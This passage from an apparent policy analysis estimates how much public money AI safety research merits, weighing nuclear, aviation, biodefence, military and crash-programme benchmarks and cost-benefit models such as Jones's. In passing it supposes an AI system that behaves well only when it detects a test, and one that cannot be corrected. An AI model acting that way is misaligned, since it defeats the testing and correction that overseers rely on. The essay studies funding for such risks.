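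Money that follows a disaster also tends to go toward preventing a repeat, as with the surge in bioweapons research after 2001. If cyberattacks remain the most visible AI incidents, governments may pay mainly for network defence and leave alignment research much as it is. Supporters of alignment research could connect it to cybersecurity, as NASA connected its asteroid search to human spaceflight, but their funding would then depend on how long politicians stay interested in cyberattacks.

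Governments can shorten the delay by preparing before they are willing to pay. Congress could authorise a larger CAISI now, and the centre could draw up a hiring plan and a project list, so that an appropriation could follow within weeks of a serious incident. This preparation would cost very little. But CAISI would still need time to recruit and build tests, so the plan would help only if the first serious incident left enough time to carry it out.

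## Which benchmark is the right one for AI?

No other field resembles AI closely enough to set its budget, so the most useful comparison is between similar kinds of work. American regulators spend about $66 million a year on nuclear safety research and $75 million on aviation safety research, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends about $2.9 billion on research into medicines and vaccines against biological threats. AI safety research probably needs at least as much American public funding as regulators spend on nuclear or aviation safety research, because engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than anyone understands advanced AI.

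Other ways of scaling the same three fields give anything from $0.9 billion to $4.7 trillion a year.

### The argument from benchmarks

People who compare AI safety budgets with nuclear or aviation budgets rarely spell out the whole argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI is about as dangerous as the older field's risk.
2. The government spends about the right amount on the older field.
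3. Public money does the same job in both.
4. The cost of that job rises with something measurable, such as an industry's revenue.

If all four are true, the government should scale the older field's budget by the measurable quantity and spend that amount on AI. If any is false, that amount could be far too high or far too low.

### Are the risks comparable?

The best-known support for this premise is a one-sentence statement from 2023, which *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes. Its signatories urged the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. They included leading AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

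That sentence is about nuclear war, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works to prevent reactor accidents. Taken literally, it supports a comparison with biodefence and arms control, not with nuclear power or aviation. It also ranks priorities without mentioning costs, and a risk that deserves urgent attention may still be cheap to reduce.

A bigger difference is that regulators can count plane crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can therefore tell that flying has become safer since the 1990s, even if it can't tell how much of the improvement it caused. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for that, but engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails and calculate the chance that several fail together. AI has had incidents but no catastrophe, and experts have no agreed list of parts whose failure would cause one. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe therefore come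 mostly from surveys and forecasts, which disagree widely.

Biological weapons are the closest match in this respect. They also have a short record, and the danger comes partly from people who adapt to the defences. An AI system might adapt too, by behaving well only when it detects a test, whereas a physical fault such as a cracked pipe doesn't change when someone inspects it.

### Is the other field's budget about right?

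American spending on civilian biodefence rose about eighteenfold between fiscal years 2001 and 2005. The chance of a biological attack may have risen in that time, or officials may have learned that it was higher than they had thought, but it is hard to believe that both budgets were about right. Using biodefence as a benchmark would have given a much higher figure in 2005 than in 2001.

Nuclear safety has the same problem on a smaller scale. The NRC's budget is about 40% lower in real terms than in 1981. Critics of the NRC think it still costs the country too much, mainly because of what its rules make companies spend. Others could point to the decline in its research and conclude that it spends too little. Neither side would accept today's budget as a neutral benchmark.

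Budgets also reflect who benefits from them. NASA's asteroid search grew because it was useful for other space missions, and laboratories and vaccine makers had reasons to protect biodefence funding after the panic passed. A budget's size is therefore weak evidence of how much should be spent on the risk, though these pressures don't make the budget wrong.

### Does public money do the same job?

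Most of the NRC's staff check reactors against standards that engineers have refined for decades, while AI researchers are still working out what the standards should be. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems that need breakthroughs, including how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers and how to understand what happens inside a model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues didn't know whether technical work could solve these problems in time. Because nobody can schedule breakthroughs the way a regulator schedules inspections, a regulator's budget is a poor guide to the cost of this research.

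Another difference is that nuclear operators and aircraft makers pay for most of the safety work in their fields, and much of it is compulsory. Each dollar spent on the NRC leads to many dollars of private spending, because the agency can shut down a reactor whose owner won't pay for repairs. CAISI can't make an AI company do anything. If Congress gave it the NRC's whole budget but no new powers, the country could get much less safety for the money than it gets from the NRC.

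The government's role in research has changed too. When Sputnik launched in 1957, the government paid for nearly two thirds of American research and development, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America’s Research and Development?* (2026). AI is mostly a private technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025. This could justify a small public budget for AI safety if companies did the safety work themselves, or a large one if that work needed independent checking.

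### Scaling three budgets to AI

The last premise is easiest to test with numbers. The example below takes the NRC's $0.97 billion, the $2.2 billion for aviation safety and the official count of $12.1 billion for biodefence, and scales each to the United States in four ways.

Scaling by function means counting only the research. It assumes that AI safety needs as much research as the older field gets now.

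Scaling by revenue assumes that safety costs rise in line with an industry's sales. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers earn $100 billion a year and American airlines earn $250 billion. American reactors produce about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $39 billion at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. This method can't include biosecurity, which has no comparable industry.

Scaling by national income means assuming that the country should spend the same share of its gross domestic product (GDP) on AI as on the older field. A current American budget needs no adjustment. The biodefence figure is from 2022, so it rises in proportion to GDP, which has grown from about $26 trillion to about $30.5 trillion.

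Scaling by expected deaths takes more guesswork:

AI budget = older field's budget × (expected AI deaths ÷ expected deaths in the older field)

- For nuclear power, suppose each reactor has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a meltdown each year and a meltdown kills 1,000 people. With 95 reactors, that is 19 expected deaths a year. Both inputs are invented.
- For airlines, take the 69 deaths in the 16 years that ended with the Washington collision of January 2025, or 4.3 a year.
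- For biosecurity, suppose a pandemic kills a million Americans once a century, or 10,000 a year on average.
- For AI, take a 2.1% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, gives this as the median view of a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. A tenth of Americans is 34 million people, so spreading the risk evenly over 78 years gives about 9,300 expected American deaths a year.

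| Scale | From nuclear safety | From aviation safety | From biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function (research only) | $66m | $75m | $2.9bn |
| Industry revenue | $2.5bn | $0.9bn | – |
| National income | $0.97bn | $2.2bn | $14bn |
| Expected deaths | $475bn | $4.7tn | $11bn |

The largest figure is about 70,000 times the smallest, mostly because of expected deaths. Without the bottom row, the ratio is about 200.

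The $4.7 trillion figure is absurd because it is based on the few airline deaths that still occur. Airline accidents now kill so few people that the government spends about $510 million a year for each expected death, but the death toll is low partly because of that spending. A benchmark based on remaining deaths therefore makes a field's spending look more generous the more deaths it prevents. The calculation should use the number of deaths that would occur without the spending, which nobody knows. If that number were 500 a year, the AI figure would fall to about $41 billion.

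The bottom row also depends on the estimate of AI risk. Lee reports a median of 12% among AI experts in the same forecasting exercise, and using that estimate would multiply every figure in the row by almost six. If the chance is 0.001%, the nuclear version gives $220 million and the biosecurity version about $5 million. Anyone confident enough in a risk estimate to use this method could skip the benchmark and compare the harm with the cost directly.

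Scaling the budget to revenue looks more objective, but it provides the money late, because research that takes ten years has to start before the industry is large. When AI developers earned $5 billion a year, the nuclear ratio would have given a budget of about $125 million, a twentieth of the figure in the table.

National income has a different flaw as a benchmark, because the result depends on which year's budget is used. The NRC expected a budget of $468 million for 1981, when American GDP was about $3.2 trillion. The same share of GDP today would be about $4.5 billion, more than four times the agency's current budget.

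Function is the best of the four scales because it compares spending on similar kinds of work. But the regulators' current research budgets are probably too low a benchmark for AI. Adjusted for inflation, the NRC spends about a third of what it spent on reactor safety research in 1995, and its research budget had already fallen steeply before then. NIH's $2.9 billion may be a better guide to the cost of work on unsolved problems, but it pays for animal studies, clinical trials and other work that AI safety doesn't need.

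### A fixed share for safety

Some researchers would compare AI safety with the rest of AI instead of with an older industry. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Science* published their paper the following May. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* similarly calls for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and for governments to fund academic and nonprofit work "in at least the same proportion".

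How much a third comes to depends on the budget it is taken from. The UK's main research funder has about £400 million a year for AI, and a third of that would be £133 million, twice the AI Security Institute's core funding. Stanford HAI's total for American contracts and grants averages $1.7 billion a year, and a third of that is about $570 million. But some of those contracts probably buy AI products instead of research, and yearly spending may have been well above the average by 2024.

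A good argument for a fixed share is that it rises automatically with AI budgets, so nobody has to forecast how fast the technology will improve. A fixed share also makes sense if what matters is how quickly safety advances relative to capability. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, so even a share much smaller than a third would have been a large change.

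The one-third share is a weak benchmark because nobody derived it from the cost of solving the problems. The paper describes it as comparable to funding for capabilities, but matching the funding of two kinds of research doesn't show how much either needs. At $450,000 per researcher, $570 million would pay for about 1,270 people, well above the 750 or so technical researchers that McAleese's count implies for the end of 2026. If a company cut its capability research by half, its required safety spending would also fall by half, even though its existing models would be just as dangerous.

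*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which shares of computing matter more than amounts. In one scenario, which is not a forecast, a company gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share works almost as well as varying it in most of the cases tested, unless safety work also makes AI more capable.

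This gives the one-third proposal some support, but it depends on the model's assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing rather than the amount. That seems wrong for some work, since a method for detecting a hidden backdoor doesn't become less useful when the developer buys more chips for something else. The cost of other work, such as repeating an experiment on each larger model, does rise with capability spending.

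A share is also hard to check. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reaching a third would take more than five times that share. But Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so the share of its researchers who work on safety could be much higher than 6%.

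Another ratio is safety's share of publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify, by title, 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It found that safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Anthropic's decline may only mean that it now writes more about its products. If a government made a one-third share for safety compulsory, companies would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary research as safety, and a lot of research could honestly go under either heading.

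### The military comparison

Lee's open letter compares spending on AI alignment with spending on defence. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military and, by Lee's estimate, $0.1 billion on AI safety, or 8,000 times less. Lee argues that a government with those budgets must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. If the military threat to the United States is equivalent to an 8% chance of losing a tenth of the population by 2100, the AI risk would have to be 0.001%.

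Lee also argues that a sceptic's estimate of the risk should account for the chance of being persuaded. Suppose a sceptic who studied the question would have a 0.05% chance of coming to agree with the experts that the risk is at least 2%. The sceptic's estimate today should then be at least 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%. To defend the present ratio, a politician would therefore have to be 99.95% sure of never being persuaded.

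The $0.1 billion is a rough estimate of worldwide funding, not American public spending. Using CAISI's $10 million, the ratio is 80,000 to 1.

One commenter on the letter objected that budgets should follow what the next dollar achieves, not the size of the risk. Lee's answer is to assume that a 10% rise in spending cuts either risk by about the same percentage. Whether that justifies an enormous AI budget can be worked out. Let R be a risk, S the spending on it and e the percentage by which 1% more spending reduces it. The next dollar then reduces the risk by:

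e × R ÷ S

If e is the same for both and AI risk stays at 2.1%, the next dollar is worth the same for AI as for defence when AI spending reaches $210 billion. That threshold is lower if the spending reduces the risk, as intended. If doubling the AI budget halves the risk (e = 1), the threshold is about $4.6 billion. Lee also considers a much more pessimistic case, in which 10% more spending cuts AI risk by only 0.1%, and the threshold is about $2 billion. Assumptions in between give up to about $15 billion.

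So the letter's reasoning supports spending billions of dollars, not hundreds of billions, and only if defence spending works as assumed. Billions would still be hundreds of times CAISI's budget. The argument is most useful for showing that anyone who defends a tiny budget has to claim either that the risk is minuscule or that money can't reduce it.

Another commenter asked what the money would buy. Lee compared the problem to an army facing drone swarms that defeat every known defence, and argued that the army would explore many possible defences rather than cut its budget. That is a fair reason to fund research, but an army already has engineers and test ranges, while the AI safety field would first have to build much of what it needs.

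The most damaging objection comes from an earlier version of the proposal, *Statement on AI Inconsistency*, which attributes the gap between the two budgets to "habit, habit, and habit". If habit explains the military budget, that budget is a strange standard for AI. The two budgets could be inconsistent because AI gets too little, the military gets too much, or both.

### Crash programmes

Another rival benchmark is the crash programme, in which a government spends heavily for a few years to reach one goal. The table gives the costs of three such programmes in recent prices.

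| Programme | Cost at the time | In real terms | Share of US GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2bn | About $33bn (2026 dollars) | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8bn | $189–309bn (2025 dollars) | 0.4% |
| Operation Warp Speed, vaccines to March 2021 | At least $20bn | About $25bn (2026 dollars) | About 0.1% |

The Manhattan and Apollo shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, and the Warp Speed share is a rough calculation.

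Even the cost of a finished programme depends on how it is measured. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* uses consumer prices to put Apollo at $189 billion, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses NASA's own index of aerospace costs and gives $309 billion. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calculated that a programme with the same share of GDP in 2019 would have cost $641 billion. The total for Operation Warp Speed similarly depends on what is counted. GAO's *The Funding* puts vaccine commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, but a Reuters story in Rappler gives more than $30 billion for developing, making and buying vaccines.

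The case for this benchmark is that it shows what a country can afford when it takes a threat seriously. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. The project's managers first expected to spend about $148 million and ended up spending roughly 15 times as much, which shows how far off early estimates can be. They paid for both uranium and plutonium production because they didn't know which would work, and Warp Speed backed six companies for a similar reason. A government that wants results quickly from uncertain research should expect to pay for some failures.

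But all three programmes had a clear test of success. The bomb exploded, the astronauts came home, and the trials showed which vaccines worked. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a future AI system will remain safe. The Congressional Research Service found a similar difference between the Manhattan and Apollo projects and federal energy research, which had conflicting goals and depended on private companies to adopt its results. AI safety research shares both features. Between 1974 and 2008, the government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology research, more than on either Manhattan or Apollo, but people generally consider its 1970s energy programmes less successful. Citing only Manhattan and Apollo also limits the benchmark to projects that succeeded.

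The same benchmark can support the opposite policy, spending public money to build AI faster. Berg and Ho were estimating how much faster the government could scale up AI, not what safety would cost. They found that spending on the scale of NASA during Apollo could pay for a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. At $450,000 per researcher, $122 billion would pay for about 270,000 safety researchers, more than 300 times the present field, so most of the money would have to go to computing or stay unspent.

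### What a benchmark can rule out

The smallest figure in the scaling table is more than six times CAISI's $10 million, and it comes from a research programme for a technology that engineers have studied since the 1940s. Someone can defend $10 million by arguing that AI risk is tiny or that other bodies should do the work, but not by claiming that the government treats other dangerous technologies the same way.

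Britain does better in this comparison. Its economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, so spending the same shares of national income would mean about $8 million for nuclear safety research, $120 million for the whole NRC and $360 million for NIH's research on biological threats. AISI's $88 million a year is within that range even before its new funding.

Benchmarks can't settle smaller disagreements about funding. IFP's $84 million and the top of FAS's range, $155 million, are both plausible next to the budgets of older fields, and choosing between them means deciding which models to test and whether to build a secure site. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared the funding of America's AI safety institute with that of institutes in other countries, and then with the retired American football player Tom Brady's yearly salary as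 a Fox commentator, which was nearly four times the institute's $10 million. The salary comparison is a memorable way to show that the institute's funding is small, but it doesn't help Congress decide whether CAISI needs its own secure site.

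## How much spending does cost-benefit analysis justify?

Cost-benefit analysis can justify an American AI safety budget of anywhere from nothing to trillions of dollars a year, depending mainly on how much the money lowers the risk. The best-known estimate, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline case and at 1% or more in most others. Those figures look far too high, because the calculation doesn't count the full cost of the spending. The case for budgets of tens of millions of dollars is much stronger, since even a tiny fall in the probability of a catastrophe would be worth that much.

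### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a money value on safety by finding out what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that sum.

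Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying behaviour, such as how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to ask people. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated, gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones uses a round $10 million.

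At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but it is a single payment that protects decades of life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. The full one-time payment for 340 million Americans would be $34 trillion.

That total is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If spending can remove only a tenth of the risk, it is worth paying at most a tenth of that total.

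### Jones's model

Jones's model adds the effect of spending. A typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. Everyone faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x), at the end of a period of about ten years. The person maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption:

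u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition can be written as:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with cautious round numbers. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption (at $56,000 a year), the justified spending is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

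The full model also needs a rule for how risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of the total.

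The average American in the model is 40 and has 40 years left to live. After ten years, three quarters of that time remains, so the 180 years of consumption become 135, and discounting at about 1% a year lowers this to 122. The condition for the best spending is then:

1 ÷ (1 − s)² = 4.23 × e^(−6.93s)

The left side rises with spending, because people who give up more consumption miss each further dollar more. The right side falls, because the easiest gains come first. At s = 10% the two sides are 1.23 and 2.12, so more spending is worthwhile. At 20% they are 1.56 and 1.06, so spending is too high. The two sides are equal at 15.8%.

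Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others at the baseline.

| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending with the alternative (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
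| Value of a life | $10m | $5m | 8.3% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. In the equation above, that happens when the number in front of e is below 1. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that number falls from 4.23 to 0.42, so the person should spend nothing. The same happens if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, or if a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part.

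Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

As a check, Jones points to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, a similar sacrifice could make sense. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Scaling the one-year loss of 4% from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives 13%, or about 1.3% a year over a decade, which is much closer to Jones's 1.8% than to 15.8%.

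### The cost of ten years' spending

The model values life in years of consumption, but it doesn't count all ten years of spending on the same scale. Giving up 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' consumption and reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points. At 122 years of consumption per life, that reduction is worth about 0.41 years' consumption, so the model's optimal level of spending costs almost four times its benefit. The cost per expected life saved is more than $26 million, although the model values a life at $10 million.

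Counting all ten years of cost divides the 4.23 in the equation by ten, and the optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero. It stays at zero until the risk is above 2.4%, then rises to 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The same correction lowers the rough 1.8% estimate to 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

Jones's simpler argument doesn't have this problem, because it spreads the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives. But it gives the value of removing the whole risk, not the amount to spend when spending removes only part of it.

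The published abstract of Jones's paper still gives the 1% result, which Gilson (2026) reported as more than $310 billion a year. Jones may well be right that the best amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but the baseline model doesn't show this once all the costs are included.

### How far does money lower the risk?

A best budget of zero follows from the assumption that spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured the real effect, and other assumptions are at least as reasonable, so the result doesn't mean that safety research is useless.

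*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, fits the productivity of safety research to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that fit, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, which compounds to about 65% over a year. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes 25% of the risk. The comparison is rough, because the first model covers a period of very fast AI progress, when a month of research may achieve far more than it does today. Still, the two assumptions are so far apart that they can't both be good guides to a budget.

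The next table keeps Jones's baseline risk of 1%, half of which is removable, and includes all ten years of cost. Only the amount of money needed to halve the removable risk changes.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best spending per year for ten years |
|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | Zero |
| $3.1 trillion | About $630bn |
| $310bn | About $170bn |
| $31bn | About $27bn |
| $3.1bn | About $3.7bn |
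| $310m | About $0.5bn |

If we assume that spending barely reduces the risk, the best budget is zero. If we assume that spending is more effective, the best budget jumps to hundreds of billions of dollars. It falls again at still higher levels of effectiveness, because a modest sum then removes nearly all of the risk that money can remove.

The calculation assumes that every halving costs the same. If the first few problems are cheap to solve and the rest are nearly impossible, the best budget could be small even though the early spending is extremely valuable.

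### Counting other people

Jones's baseline assumes a selfish person who ignores foreigners and future generations. Counting a future population as large as today's raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, and the average across the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%.

A later extension of the model adds concern for people in other countries. Its typical person can spend money on consumption, AI safety or saving strangers' lives. How much countries give in life-saving foreign aid shows how much they care about strangers. Preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people, so even weak concern for each of them adds up. Including this concern raises Jones's rough figure from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

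There are about 23 foreigners for every American, so if Americans value a foreigner's life at a twentieth of their own, counting foreigners slightly more than doubles the benefit. But the extension starts from the 1.8%, so its 4% is probably also about ten times too high. Foreign aid is also an imperfect measure of altruism, since governments give it partly for diplomatic reasons.

Giving full weight to all possible future people would increase the benefits enormously. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't do this, because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending than governments provide, even if it counts only people alive today.

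### What people would pay for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated what people would pay to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe, the probability of which is informally called p(doom). In their scenarios, an AI that can do all economic work takes over the world's main decisions. If its goals fit human interests, the economy grows by 5–40% a year. If they don't, humanity dies out, either immediately or later.

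The most quoted result assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a further 1% chance that the AI turns out to be impossible to correct and causes extinction after 50 years. People would give up at least 12% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid both risks. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they would give up 25%. At the same rates, they would give up 87.5% to avoid a single 10% risk of immediate extinction.

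These results assume that extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit. Growiec and Prettner think it is more realistic to assume that the benefit levels off, so that even enormous wealth can't make up for a substantial risk of losing everything. In their main example, this means society should build such an AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

People would pay the 12% after an AI takeover, out of an economy that is growing very fast, so it is not a budget for 2027. Growiec and Prettner link the 1% risks to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the overall probability of doom below 0.01%. In their illustration of his view, an AI takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening, and the two 1% risks apply only if it does. Someone who holds this view today would pay roughly 0.1% of consumption to remove the risk, or about $20 billion a year in the United States.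 That is about 2,000 times CAISI's budget, but a hundredth or less of what people would pay after a takeover.

The 12% also depends on how much value is placed on an ordinary life. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed for life to be worth living, which makes each year of life extremely valuable. If people consumed only 50 times that minimum, the 12% would fall to about 5%.

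Because the calculation puts a price on complete safety, it doesn't need to include a way of achieving it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society is greatly underinvesting in AI safety research. This is plausible only if research can provide a reasonable part of the safety that people want.

### Disputed risks

The size of the risk is almost as uncertain as the effect of spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates from 0% to nearly 100%, along with 0.38% from a group of superforecasters.

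Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises several doubts about the survey in a set of slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* People are bad at judging small probabilities, and the framing of a question can change their answers. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's questions came from people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley accept that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly after small changes in wording, but they expect their own conclusion to hold as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

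That defence works for modest budgets but not for Jones's. With all ten years of cost included, the baseline model gives zero spending at a 2% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and both risk estimates are well within the range of expert opinion.

But uncertainty can be a reason to spend more. Lashkari notes that a government might prepare for the worst plausible estimate instead of the average one. The government will also learn more about the danger over time, which isn't possible in Jones's model because people choose their spending only once. A government could therefore start with research on how large the risk is, and raise or cut the rest of the budget later.

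### Is extinction the sum of single deaths?

All these estimates take a value from small, everyday risks and apply it to the death of everyone at once. A worker's decision to accept higher pay for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death doesn't show how much that worker values preventing extinction.

The value may not even be constant for one person. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, discusses the view of Richard Posner, a judge and scholar, that people's willingness to pay doesn't rise in proportion to the risk. Posner conjectured that people might want no compensation for a minuscule risk. The paper rejects this approach, arguing that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it. That seems right for public policy, because a 1 in a million risk to 340 million people kills 340 of them on average, even if none of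 them would pay anything to avoid it.

Extinction could be worse than the sum of individual deaths, because it also ends families, cultures and every later generation. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept risks to themselves more readily than risks to humanity, because their children can outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies an opposing effect, in which people who think extinction is more likely value the distant future less and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. The amount people would pay to prevent extinction in a dangerous world may therefore understate what they would lose.

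Spending on asteroid defense suggests that governments value protection from extinction much less than protection from car crashes. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimated that about $3 billion of American spending had halved the risk of an impact that would kill most Americans. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 83,000 and saves about 4,100 lives on average, at a cost of about $0.75 million each. Jones's model values the years a person has left after a decade at $7.5 million. At that value per life, the government should have been willing to spend up to ten times as much.

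This doesn't show that $7.5 million is wrong. Chevalier reports that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, so the public probably isn't indifferent. People may struggle to judge whether a budget is large enough for such a small risk. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. This reason could be stronger with AI, since a country that avoids the cost of safety might also gain an economic advantage.

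Chevalier accepts Jones's main point that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. The asteroid example mainly shows that governments may not make such an investment even when it is worthwhile according to an economic model.

### The global health objection

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) is a forum post about Jones's paper. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) One commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. A government that values a life at $10 million would be willing to pay 2,000 times as much. The commenter argued that if the aim is to save lives, the money would do more good spent on things such as malaria treatment, where the result is much more certain.

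The $10 million is the value of an American life in a cost-benefit analysis, whereas the $5,000 is what it costs to save a life in a poor country. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who normally use the $10 million to decide on safety rules for their own citizens. The American government doesn't cancel a road safety programme even if the same money would save more people abroad.

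This answers the objection for a government that puts its own citizens first, but not for a donor who cares equally about everyone. Such a donor should compare the cost per life saved, and AI safety could still do well because a catastrophe would kill so many people. IFP's $84 million for an equipped CAISI would save 16,800 lives if health charities could save one for every $5,000. To save as many in expectation, from a world population of 8.2 billion, CAISI would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 490,000. Nobody can show that it would, whereas health charities can measure their results. But if a government is choosing between AI safety and ordinary domestic spending, the comparison with global health is a reason to increase foreign aid, not to cut AI safety.

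### Why the models and the budgets are so far apart

The models start with the value of what people could lose. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so removing even a small part of the risk is worth a huge sum. Institute budgets start with a list of tasks, so IFP's 184 staff cost the same whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

People are often willing to pay a lot to avoid other catastrophes too. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, found that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. In the United States, that would be well over $1 trillion a year, more than a hundred times what the country spends on biodefence. Neglect may explain some of the gap, but much of it exists because complete protection from pandemics isn't available.

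Another difference is that the models' spending needn't go to research. The 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 comparison was lost economic activity, most of which never appeared in a government budget. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. If a country slows its AI industry, the value of the products it gives up counts as part of its spending on safety. Lashkari put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so spending Jones's minimum of 1% entirely on safety research would roughly match that investment.

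A more useful way to judge a specific budget is to calculate how much it would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. The table includes only American lives, valued at $10 million each.

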